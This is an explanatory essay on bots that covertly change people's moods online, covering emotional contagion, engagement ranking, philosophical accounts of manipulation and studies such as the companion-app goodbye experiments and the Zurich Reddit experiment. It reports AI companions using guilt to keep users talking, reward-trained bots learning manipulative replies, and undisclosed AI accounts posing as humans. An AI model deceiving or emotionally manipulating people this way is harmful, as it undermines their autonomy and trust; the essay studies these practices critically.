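# Bots that secretly change how people feel online: ethics, platform rules and law

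## What mood-changing bots are and how they work

A bot is a software-run account or conversational program that produces or sends messages with little or no human action for each one. Bots on social networks can like posts, send friend requests, publish new or borrowed text and join discussions, according to MediaWell's research review *Algorithms, Automation, and Misinformation* (2020). Other bots run inside apps, where people talk to them one-on-one. Some of this activity makes people angrier, sadder, calmer or happier, often without their knowing that they are dealing with software. People disagree about whether this wrongs users and what platforms and lawmakers should do about it.

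### What counts as a bot

A bot's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its aim. A bot is undisclosed if its operator lets people believe it is human. The bot doesn't have to claim to be human, because an ordinary name and a photograph can be enough to give that impression. Disclosure means telling users that an account or conversation partner is automated, through a label, a profile note or a statement in the conversation.

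The definition of a bot does not include its purpose. Ng (2026) argues in *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* that the same automation can serve good ends as well as harmful ones, and so objects to the many writers who have defined bots by the harm they do.

The amount of automation that makes an account a bot is harder to define. *Exploring social bots* (2024) adopts a definition that requires an account to be "automated enough" to post or interact, without specifying how much automation that takes. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) describes accounts that combine automation with human control, often called cyborgs. Its examples include a broadcaster's account that tweets automatically under occasional supervision, and the real profiles that volunteers handed over for political automation in the 2017 British general election. A volunteer's profile is a bot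 while software writes and sends its messages. Someone who only schedules posts is not running a bot, because a human wrote each one. A sockpuppet, which is a false identity that a human operates by hand, is not a bot either, though press coverage of "Russian bots" has often treated the two as the same.

Estimates of how many accounts are bots depend on the threshold used to classify them. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) classed between 42% and 55% of accounts in the core of a Black Lives Matter retweet network from June 2020 as automated, depending on how high a probability score they required. Some of those accounts probably belong to very active humans.

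### Mood, emotion and sentiment score

Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, names duration and an identifiable cause as the most reliable ways to tell moods from emotions. In Lane's examples, an athlete's anger at an official's decision is an emotion because it is short and about something, while irritability that lasts through weeks of accumulated fatigue is a mood. Similarly, *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* treats having an object as essential to an emotion, and *Mood effects on semantic processes* describes mood as a diffuse background state that rarely attaches to a particular person or thing.

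A bot may provoke brief anger without changing a person's mood. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that pattern for feeds, with no bots involved. When researchers changed how much partisan hostility participants saw, the anger and sadness they reported while scrolling shifted, but no significant difference remained after the experiment. Calling many of these bots "mood-changing" therefore goes beyond the evidence, since few studies follow people's feelings for long enough to detect a mood.

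Most do not ask people about their feelings. They use software to compute a sentiment score, which rates how positive or negative a text's words are. This score may not reflect what people feel, because they may not write what they feel, or because readers or software may misjudge what they wrote. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, tested how well readers and software judge emotion in text. They had 1,101 people supply 7,200 of their own posts and label the emotion each expressed, then asked readers and software to identify that emotion in a subset of the posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the writer, the readers' majority vote scored 0.48 and the best model about 0.51. Individual readers agreed with one another more (0.57) than with the writer (0.47), so even a consensus among readers can miss what the writer meant.

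A sentiment score is indirect, noisy evidence of how a person feels, and averaging over many posts helps only somewhat. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* cites low to moderate correlations between a person's sentiment scores over time and their answers to emotion questionnaires.

### How a bot can affect feelings

The simplest way for a bot to change people's moods is to write a post or reply that they read. If the message is furious, frightening or kind, the reader's feelings move towards that emotion or react against it. Psychologists use the term "emotional contagion" for the tendency to take on the feelings that others express. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* describes an experiment in which Facebook tested this by altering how many positive or negative posts some users saw. A single bot may have little effect. According to *A field experiment of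 social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), people react less strongly to bots than to other humans, but bots can make up for this through persistence, good placement and numbers.

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, looked for signs of this on Twitter during the Extinction Rebellion climate protests of late 2019. They compared 303 people who had replied to a bot with 184 similar people who had not, over the 30 days before and after. The tweets of those who had replied became more negative by comparison. People who had met astroturfing bots, which fake independent public support or anger through many controlled accounts, also tweeted more, while those who had met other bots tweeted less. The study measured the sentiment of tweets and how much people tweeted, not their mood. People may also reply to a provocative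 bot just when they are already getting angrier, and matching them on their public profiles cannot rule that out.

The tone of a discussion can change without hostility. *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development* (2026) examined 1,511 discussions in software projects where bots do routine chores, and found that the emotional tone of human comments differed before and after a bot commented. Again, software judged the tone from the text, and the tone of a discussion may change as the work progresses even without a bot.

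A bot can also affect feelings without writing a word, by liking and reposting what humans have written. Likes and shares are signals that people trust when they judge what is popular, as *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) notes, and bots can fake them. The larger effect runs through engagement ranking, which orders a feed by how likely each post is to draw clicks, replies and shares. X, formerly Twitter, published its current ranking code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. Notes to the code from X give the principle: a model predicts the chance that a given user will like, reply to, repost or click on a post, multiplies each chance by a weight, and adds up the results. In symbols:

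score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The model learned its predictions from past likes, replies and reposts. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, argues that this favours emotional content and insults because they draw quick reactions.

An invented example shows how the two routes can work together. A town plans to close its swimming pool, and an operator with 300 undisclosed bots wants to make the plan's opponents furious. Twenty of the bots pose as local parents and write that the mayor laughed at the petition. Some opponents believe it, and one of them, a real resident, writes a bitter post. The other 280 bots like, repost and reply to the resident's post.

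Suppose the platform weights a like at 1, a repost at 5 and a reply at 10. The model had predicted a 2% chance that a typical neighbour would like the bitter post, a 0.2% chance of a repost and a 0.5% chance of a reply, which gives a score of 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.08. A calm post about the pool's finances scores 0.11 and ranks higher. If the model counts the bots' activity as human interest, its predictions for the bitter post might rise to 3%, 0.4% and 1%. The post then scores 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.15 and overtakes the calm one. Neighbours who never saw a bot's message now read a real person's angry post, so a label on the bots' profiles would not have alerted them to the bots' influence.

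The example works only if the platform fails to filter out the bots. MediaWell cites a study of attacks on Twitter's trending topics in Turkey, in which bots pushed the chosen keyword into the list in 90% of cases. There is also evidence for the last step, in which ranking affects how people feel. Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 Twitter users rate posts from their ranked feed and from a chronological one (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 of a standard deviation, and users said those posts made them feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The study measured self-reported emotion about single posts and did not look at bots.

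In private conversation, by contrast, the bot can adjust to one person. It bases each reply on the user's message and whatever it has stored about the user, and the user's reaction shapes the next reply. Timing can matter as much as wording. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. A language model played the user and said goodbye 1,200 times across six popular apps. In 37% of cases the companion appealed to guilt, hinted teasingly at something the user would miss, or used a similar tactic.

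In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such answers raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the effect. The study measured how long people stayed and how much they wrote, so it shows that emotions affected what people did during the conversation, but not what mood they were in the next day.

### Who runs these bots, and why

States and political groups use bots to energize supporters, wear down opponents or change the subject. According to MediaWell, a network of bots flooded Arabic hashtags about the Syrian civil war with unrelated posts in 2012. Only a third of the bots that researchers found on Russian-language Twitter were pro-government, and in Venezuela the most active bots supported the radical opposition. Public data seldom reveals who runs a political bot, so confident claims that a particular government is responsible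 deserve some suspicion.

Sellers of fake followers and likes let the buyer decide what to promote and have no interest of their own in how it makes people feel. In the climate protest study, about 7% of the bots resembled purchased fake followers. Some sellers use poorly paid workers instead of software, because human clicks get past the filters more easily.

For companies, the motive is revenue. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, as De Freitas and colleagues point out, and all of these grow when users stay longer. Such a company may make users feel guilty only because guilt is one of the things that delay them from leaving.

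Researchers run bots to learn how they affect people, and some have done so without telling those people. A University of Zurich team, for example, secretly tested whether AI-written comments changed opinions on a Reddit debating forum. Others use bots to help. Activists have used them to recruit volunteers against corruption in Latin America, and Ng's computer simulations suggest that well-designed bots can slow the spread of false information. Those projects aimed to change behaviour and beliefs, but someone who wanted to comfort strangers could use the same tools.

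### What language models changed

Most of the social media bots that Gorwa and Guilbeault surveyed in 2018 posted scripted messages or copied other users, and could not hold a conversation. Conversational programs had existed since the 1960s, when ELIZA answered users from a list of prepared phrases, but they mostly ran separately from social media accounts. An operator who wanted to argue convincingly with strangers had to pay people to write the replies.

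Language models generate new text in response to whatever they are given, so one account can now argue, console or flirt in fluent prose, keep up a consistent character and remember earlier exchanges, with much less human effort. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) write in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that varied wording defeats detectors built to catch identical posts. They also write, partly as a forecast, that groups of such bots could match their messages to the emotional habits of each community.

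The change helped tailored conversation most, because scripts could barely do it. Mass liking gained least because it requires no writing, although accounts that talk like people are harder to find and remove.

### Four test cases and three views

Arguments about these bots go wrong when each side has a different bot in mind. Four cases keep the differences in view.

- An undisclosed bot angers a political group. Its operator has it pose as a fellow supporter and post provocations, so that members become angrier and more active.
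- An undisclosed bot cheers up lonely users. It writes kindly to people who say they are alone, and they take it for a friendly stranger.
- An app sends fake messages that upset or tease users into paying. A dating app might announce a message from an admirer who does not exist and charge a fee to open it.
- A labelled companion bot uses guilt to keep a user talking. The user knows that it is software, tries to say goodbye, and gets an answer about how lonely it will be.

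Some people think secretly changing someone's mood is manipulation, meaning influence that works by tricking a person or bypassing their judgement, and that it is wrong even if the person ends up happier. Others judge by results and would allow an undisclosed bot that does enough good and little harm. Defenders of free speech regard a bot's messages as speech and want the law to restrict them only if they cause a definite harm such as fraud.

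Each view depends on different facts. Anyone who judges by results needs to know whether bots change how people feel, by how much and for how long. The size of the effect matters less to the charge of manipulation, since an attempt to trick someone can be wrong even when it fails. That charge depends heavily on whether disclosure removes the trick or leaves the pressure in place, as it seems to with the guilt-inducing companion. For the free-speech view, it matters whether platforms can find undisclosed bots without silencing humans by mistake, and whether existing law already covers the worst cases.

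## The case that secretly changing someone's mood is manipulation

Calling an influence "manipulation" is usually an accusation, so people who accuse mood-changing bots of it must show both that the influence is manipulation and that it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) treats these as separate questions. It also distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which forces a choice by threats or heavy pressure. Secretly lifting or lowering someone's mood is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but the same is true of harmless influences such as dressing up for a date, so something more must distinguish manipulation from them.

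### Four accounts of manipulation

The account of manipulation most often applied to the internet is that it is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as influencing someone's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without their awareness, or in a way that stops them from becoming aware. They imagine a martini lover who ought not to drink. If friends parade martinis in front of the drinker, this is not manipulation, because the drinker can recognise the temptation and weigh it. Other friends, who know that the drinker worries about gaining weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them, and the drinker stays sober. This is manipulation even though the decision is a better one, because the drinker acted on somebody else's plan without knowing there was one.

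An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a Coke without thinking. Few real tactics work like that, since the target of flattery or a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. A looser definition that covers every non-rational influence would include frightening photographs on cigarette packets, which don't seem manipulative. Some defenders of the idea therefore say that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse without bypassing it.

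The philosopher Robert Noggle sets an ideal for each of three states of mind. A belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, and an emotion should suit the situation. He defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense when he makes him jealous without good reason.

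In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that a person manipulates by aiming to make someone do, think or feel something while disregarding whether the chosen method reveals any reasons for it. One of Klenk's examples is a meditation app that sends reminders. The designers manipulate users if they chose the reminders because they increase use of the app, even if the users benefit, but not if they chose them because they show users why meditating is worthwhile. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but changed the term to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan carefully.

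### Why mood is a special case

A resident can check a bot's claim that the mayor laughed at a petition, but if a bot just makes the resident gloomy, there is no claim to check. *In the Mood* reports the philosopher Robert Roberts's view that people have reasons for their emotions, while moods tend to have only causes. A gift is a reason to be grateful, for example, whereas a happy tune cheers people up without giving them a reason to be cheerful. People can resist a false claim by asking for evidence, but they can't resist a tune's effect that way.

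A mood also affects how a person judges things that had no part in causing it. Emerson compared moods to "many colored lenses", in a passage that Gallegos uses as the epigraph to a paper on moods and perception. A woman who has become irritable after a week of hostile replies from bots may judge a neighbour's remark, a news story and her sister's silence more harshly than she otherwise would. She will explain each judgement by the neighbour, the story or the sister, and not by the bots, so she has no reason to correct for their influence.

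Fischer (2022) suggests in *Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media* that after the 2020 election, Donald Trump's strategists wanted to stir up not only anger and fear but also a mood of mistrust in democratic voting. A voter might check a claim about one voting machine, find it false, and stay just as mistrustful.

It is less certain how strongly moods affect judgement. Psychologists have linked sadness to slower reasoning and closer attention to detail, and elation to faster reasoning and less attention to detail. But The Experimental Philosophy Blog reports that experiments attempting to change people's emotions have had little effect on their answers to philosophical questions. Sunstein opens *Manipulation* with Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion, but that experiment measured only the emotional words in people's later posts, not their judgement. The example of the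 woman with the sister therefore illustrates what could happen, and nobody has shown that bots do this to many people. The point about checking is stronger, because a mood gives people nothing to check, however large or small its effects are.

Moods are also hard to fit into two of the accounts. For Noggle, an emotion is faulty when it does not suit its situation, but a mood need not be about any particular situation. *Can Non Intentional Moods Be Rational* (Kos, 2024) notes that some philosophers answer that a mood can be an appropriate response to a person's whole environment. Gloom would then be faulty in someone whose life is going well, though an operator seldom knows how a stranger's life is going. Susser and colleagues describe manipulation as influence on a person's decision-making, but a man who feels a little less gloomy one evening may not have decided anything. Klenk's definition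 covers this case because it includes feeling as well as doing and thinking.

### Two things a bot can hide

An undisclosed bot conceals that it is a machine, and it may also conceal that its messages are meant to produce a feeling. A bot can hide one of these without the other. The University of Zurich's experiment hid the machine, but the aim of persuading was fairly open because members of the debating forum expected others to try to change their minds. Users of a labelled companion bot that uses guilt know it is a machine but may not know what the guilt is for. A labelled bot that offers to calm its user down is open about both what it is and what it is trying to do.

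Researchers who define manipulation by AI do not always distinguish hiding an aim from hiding who is speaking. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as covertly steering beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This makes the hidden aim essential and leaves out the speaker's identity. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list several things people may not know, including how a system decides, how its makers trained it and whether a system is operating. They find it unclear which of these matter.

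When a bot poses as a person to change someone's mood, much of its emotional effect comes from the false identity. A lonely person takes much of their comfort from the thought that somebody noticed, and much of a party member's anger comes from seeing that a fellow member is furious. The speaker's identity hardly matters for many other messages, such as a flood warning, which is just as useful when software wrote it.

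Susser and colleagues explain why this counts as hiding something. People cannot know every influence on them, so they rely on assumptions that are usually sound. Smokers who see a frightening picture on a packet can guess that health officials put it there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the same picture so that smokers would take up drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated. People who receive a warm reply online also tend to assume that a person wrote it and meant it. Labelling the reply as a bot's corrects the belief that a person wrote it, but does not tell people why the operator wants them to feel better. Only experiments can show whether the label weakens the feeling.

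### The four test cases

Taken literally, the idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits none of the four test cases, because the target still reasons in each one. The table therefore uses the later version of the idea, in which manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse.

| Test case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Worse reasoning | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
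|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed bot angers a political group | Yes | Yes, if anger crowds out relevant facts | Yes, because members take it for one of their own | Yes, if the operator picks posts for the anger they cause |
| Undisclosed bot cheers up lonely users | Yes, if it affects their decisions | Not clearly, since gloom can distort reasoning too | Yes, because they think a person cares | Depends on how the operator picks messages |
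| App's fake messages upset or tease users into paying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled companion uses guilt to keep a user talking | No, if the user sees what the guilt is for | Yes, if guilt gets more weight than it deserves | Yes, if the guilt is out of place | Yes, if the guilt is there only to keep users |

The fake admirer on a dating app is clearly manipulative, because a lie persuades the user to pay. The angering bot is nearly as clear a case. But if everything it posts is true and the group has good grounds for anger, the anger is appropriate, and under Noggle's account the only fault would be the false belief about who was speaking.

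The accounts differ on whether the cheering bot is manipulative. Anne Barnhill, who otherwise follows Noggle closely, counts an influence as manipulation only if it typically or probably goes against the target's own interest, so a bot that reliably helps lonely people might not count. It would count on Noggle's original account, since the operator knows that the friendly stranger does not exist. Klenk's account depends on how the operator chose the messages. One operator might write that the local library runs a games evening because that gives a lonely person a reason for hope. Another might test a thousand phrases and keep whichever ones raised users' sentiment scores. Only the second is indifferent to reasons, though both let people believe that they are talking to a human being.

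Writers disagree most sharply about the labelled companion. Susser and colleagues deny that an open guilt trip is manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the pressure but cannot resist it has been coerced, while someone who could resist but gives in has acted on bad reasons. Klenk replies with cases in which people see exactly how someone is trying to influence them and are influenced anyway. In one, a moderate Republican knows that radicals on Twitter want to provoke her emotionally, but she still ends up resenting the media and the left.

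Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether an operator has manipulated someone depends on how alert the victim is. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An operator whose trick fails has still used a manipulative practice. The distinction does not help with cases where users recognise that an operator is making them feel guilty and give in anyway.

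Noggle's recent work offers a reason to count such pressure as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now argues that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that the mistake can be a choice against one's own better judgement. A user who wanted to go to bed but stayed for another half hour out of guilt may have made that mistake. The companion-app experiments by De Freitas and colleagues fit this explanation, since people kept writing for reasons other than enjoyment, but the experiments did not measure whether people thought they should have left.

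Susser and colleagues could also argue that a label doesn't tell users why the companion behaves as it does. Users may know that they are talking to software and still think a sad goodbye is part of its character, when the company keeps it because it makes people stay longer. On that reading, the companion is manipulative on all four accounts, and its influence is hidden from all users except those who understand the commercial purpose.

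### Why it might be wrong even when it helps

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A more common view is that manipulation always or nearly always counts against an action, but that weightier reasons can sometimes justify it. Harm to the victim cannot be the only objection to manipulation, because then an operator who secretly cheered people up would need no justification.

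One explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. Susser and colleagues, in the companion article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), call this a deeper harm than lost money. Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices and that courtship would hardly survive without some manipulation. Her opponents reply that people who choose based on false information are less able to achieve their own goals, and so lose autonomy even if the choice is still theirs.

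Another explanation is that a manipulator operates people as if they were devices. Massimo Renzo extends this to manipulation that helps. He argues that someone who manipulates you for the sake of your happiness has taken your happiness as a goal, but has not treated you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This is the best argument against a bot that secretly cheers people up. Lonely people may well want to feel better, but they may also want comfort to come from someone who knows them, and the bot's operator has made that choice without asking them.

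Sunstein judges two attempts to comfort people differently. During the Second World War the philosopher John Rawls, then a soldier, heard a pastor tell the troops that God was aiming their bullets at the Japanese and protecting them from Japanese fire. Rawls was furious, and Sunstein thinks the pastor treated the men with contempt. Years later Sunstein's mother told his father that hospital tests had found nothing serious, when he had a fatal brain tumour. Sunstein does not know whether she was wrong. She knew the man she was lying to very well, whereas the operator of a bot that secretly cheers people up deceives strangers and can know little about what they would want. The operator therefore owes them a justification, though a good enough one may be possible.

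### Friends, music and advertising

Friends, songs and advertisements often change people's moods, and hardly anyone would call a lullaby manipulation. People choose to put on a sad song, knowing roughly how it will make them feel. Audiences at a play expect the actors to try to affect their emotions, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may not be wrong.

A friend's kindness cheers people up partly because it is evidence that the friend cares, which gives them good reason to feel comforted. An undisclosed bot that copies the friend's words produces the same effect without giving them that reason.

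Advertising is harder to excuse, and some of it is probably manipulative. Sunstein's puzzle cases include a campaign advertisement that sets ugly photographs of an opponent to terrifying music. Viewers can at least see that it is an advertisement and which candidate it favours.

A defender of bots might add that something will affect people's moods anyway, so an operator may as well choose what. A similar defence exists for nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. The encyclopedia answers it with the example of a crowded train, where passengers are bound to bump into one another. That does not entitle one of them to bump a rival job candidate out of the door just as it closes.

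These replies do not show that every hidden attempt to change a mood is seriously wrong. Shlomo Cohen thinks that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly is manipulation, but of a kind that is a normal and valuable part of social life. A good host does this for a shy guest without announcing it. The complaint against the cheering bot has to rest chiefly on the false impression that a person is there, not on the unspoken aim alone.

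### Can a program manipulate without intending to?

Manipulation seems to require intent, and Susser and colleagues say that someone must mean the influence to be hidden. With most undisclosed bots, the operator has the intention and the software carries it out, so it doesn't matter if the program itself intends nothing. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes the same point about designers, and adds that the law could consider whether they should have foreseen the harm, as it does with negligence.

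The problem is greater when nobody chose the tactic. Suppose a company trains a companion bot only to make conversations longer. The bot tries many kinds of reply, and the training strengthens those that keep people talking. Some of those replies make users feel guilty, although no employee wrote or wanted them.

Philosophers do not always require a deliberate plan before they call a person's conduct manipulative, which weakens the objection that a bot without one manipulates only in a looser sense, or not at all. Marcia Baron holds that it is enough to aim at getting what one wants and to be reckless about how. A company that rewards long conversations and never checks how its bot gets them fits that description. On Klenk's later account, manipulation requires no intention at all, only a function. The bot gives the replies it does because they hold users' attention, whether or not they show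 anyone a reason to stay. Klenk admits that this account risks calling far too many AI systems manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues describe four criteria that could define manipulation by a machine. The criteria apply to the imagined companion as follows.

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Here guilt lengthens the conversation and a longer conversation earns more reward, so the incentive runs through the user's feelings.
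- **Intent.** A system has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This implies nothing about consciousness. One possible test is to change the circumstances. If guilty users began to leave sooner and the bot switched to teasing them, guilt was probably a means to an end and not a phrase it had picked up from novels.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A label reduces it but need not remove it.
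- **Harm.** One definition asks whether the person would have been better off, on balance, without the action.

These criteria do not give an agreed definition of manipulation. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, and researchers have no settled way to measure intent. If manipulation requires harm, a bot that does its users good by cheering them up is not manipulative. Judging harm also means deciding what someone's mood would and should have been without the bot, which is partly a question of values.

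AI researchers, like philosophers, disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) discuss the European Union's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques. They call covertness a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails for guilt trips, which can be manipulative without being covert.

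Carroll and colleagues also describe a way to reduce the danger of manipulation without settling its definition. Designers could list the parts of a person's state that a system should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs and moods. A companion bot trained this way would have no incentive to make users feel guilty. The remedy would make no sense for a bot meant only to cheer people up, but its users could agree to that purpose in advance. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for making a system safe, whatever it learns to do.

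### Would a covert human be any less wrong?

A human who hides this aim is no better than a bot in that respect. If the operator replaced the bots with people paid to type the same messages under the same false names, the party members would still believe that a fellow supporter was angry and still not know that someone wanted them angry. Iago manipulates Othello without software, and none of the four accounts of manipulation mentions it.

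The lonely users' case changes a little when the writer is a bot. A paid letter-writer who pretends to be a friend has at least read what the users wrote, and may come to care about them or stop when someone seems to be getting worse. With a bot, nobody may have read their messages at all, so the belief that consoled them is further from the truth.

In their introduction to a collection of essays on online manipulation, Jongepier and Klenk give scale as one reason for special concern. One operator using bots can run thousands of conversations at once and tailor each to the person in it, which few people could do without them. Scale increases the number of people wronged and the damage to public debate, but it does not make deceiving any one of them worse. A large enough office of typists could do much the same to a political group, and the group's members would have the same complaint.

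## The case that good results can justify undisclosed bots

People who judge actions by their results may accept that an undisclosed bot manipulates people and still think it right to run one, because they object to deception only for its usual effects, such as bad decisions, hurt feelings and distrust. They still need a reason for the secrecy, because the operator gains nothing by deceiving people if a labelled bot would comfort or calm them just as well.

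Some benefits plausibly depend on secrecy. A rebuke on a forum shows a man what people there think of him only if it comes from a fellow member rather than a machine. Researchers also have a motive for secrecy when they use bots as "confederates", a role long filled by people who secretly play a part in an experiment. Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016), in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, point out that findings from such bots may be convincing only if participants think the bots are human.

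Defenders can cite three projects with kind aims, though none of them measured anyone's mood.

### Friendly hashtags on Twitter

In late 2014 a team at the Technical University of Denmark ran 39 Twitter bots that looked human at a glance. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes how the bots recycled popular tweets, posted at irregular intervals and followed a daily sleep-wake cycle. The bots gained about 25,000 followers, then promoted eight new hashtags, including #getyourflushot, #highfiveastranger and #somethinggood, the last of which invited people to share a recent happy experience. Students wrote the original tweets, and software retweeted and liked posts.

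The team wanted to know how such messages spread. In the simpler of two models, every sighting of a message gives the same independent chance of a retweet. If a user sees any given tweet with probability q and passes on a tweet they have seen with probability ρ, the chance of a retweet after N tweets is

1 − (1 − ρq)^N

In the rival model, the chance of a retweet depends on how many different accounts a message comes from, and rises steeply near some threshold number. This model fitted the data better at every value of q the team tried.

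That result gives an operator a reason not to disclose its bots. Thirty-nine accounts look like 39 people who each decided that flu shots were a good idea, and a label would show that one team chose the message for all of them. But the team did not run labelled bots for comparison, so nobody knows how much a label would have weakened the effect.

Emilio Ferrara, one of the researchers, concluded in Dawson (2017), *Twitter Bots for Good*, that bots can "trigger or foster good behaviors". Several of the hashtags drew more than a hundred retweets and likes. But the study measured retweets, so it cannot show whether anyone got a flu shot or felt better. Not every message was an obvious public service either, as one hashtag spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco.

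### Polite replies to insults

Reddit is a discussion site made up of forums called subreddits, run by volunteer moderators. Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, put a bot on two of them, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, to reply to people who attacked other users. To disguise the bot, they bought an account with a posting history, gave it a male username and made it wait three to six minutes before replying. One of the experimenters also posted from the account by hand every day, about octopuses, jazz albums and other people's homework, because an account that only replied to attacks would have looked odd.

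Some of the bot's replies expressed sympathy and then disapproval, some appealed to general standards of respect, and others reminded the attacker that there were people "of flesh and blood" on the other side of the screen. The team then used software to identify personal attacks and compared the share of each user's comments that contained one in the 60 days before and after.

| Bot's reply | Users | Attacks before | Attacks after |
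|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General standards | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| None (comparison group) | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The fall is small in absolute terms, about six fewer attacks per thousand comments, and the study's design leaves doubt about whether the bot caused it. The comparison group came from other subreddits, as the researchers acknowledge. The bot also intervened just after an attack, when people may have been unusually angry and about to calm down anyway, whereas the team picked the comparison group's dates at random. The team also kept only users who commented at least as much afterwards as before, which excluded anyone who took offence at the bot and stopped posting.

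Samurai Labs, the company that built the bot, also reports a decline across all of r/MensRights, from 0.90% of comments in early 2019 to 0.73% that summer, but that comparison has no control group.

Bilewicz and colleagues did not test labelled bots either. Axios' *Fighting hate with AI-powered retorts* (2019) suggested that a similar project's replies might backfire if trolls knew bots were policing them. William Wang, a computer scientist on that project, nevertheless thought bots would have to declare themselves at the start.

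### AI-written comfort at Koko

The trial closest to the bot that cheers up lonely users took place at Koko, a service where people describe their troubles and strangers write back. In October 2022, Koko let its volunteers use GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to draft replies that they could edit, send or throw away. About 4,000 people received some 30,000 of these messages. A volunteer approved each one, so the system was not a fully automated bot.

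Koko co-founder Rob Morris described the trial on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that users had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone and that response times had halved. He added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." Many readers concluded that Koko had tricked people in distress and told them later.

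Morris called this a misunderstanding. He told Gizmodo (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*) that the "people" in that tweet were his own team, that Koko had explained the arrangement when users signed up, and that each message carried a note naming Koko Bot as co-writer. According to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023), he also said Koko hadn't needed consent because users had accepted its standard agreement. Straub and Burton (2025) note in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* that ethics committees reject that argument.

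Morris says users knew about the AI and still liked the messages, which would make Koko evidence that people can find messages comforting even when they know AI was involved. His critics think that learning about the AI did spoil the comfort, but that Koko had by then deceived people who were asking for help. Neither version does much to support secrecy. The ratings measured what users thought of a message, not how they felt a day or a week later, and Koko ended the trial after a few days because Morris found the messages "kind of sterile".

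### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-known experiment with undisclosed bots tried to change people's opinions rather than their moods. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran AI-driven accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit with nearly four million members. People there post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas.

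The team's unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software assigned each new post at random to one of three treatments. In the first, language models wrote replies after seeing only the post. In the second, which personalised the replies, the models also received another model's guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the software produced 16 drafts, a language model chose one through knockout rounds, and the account posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment.

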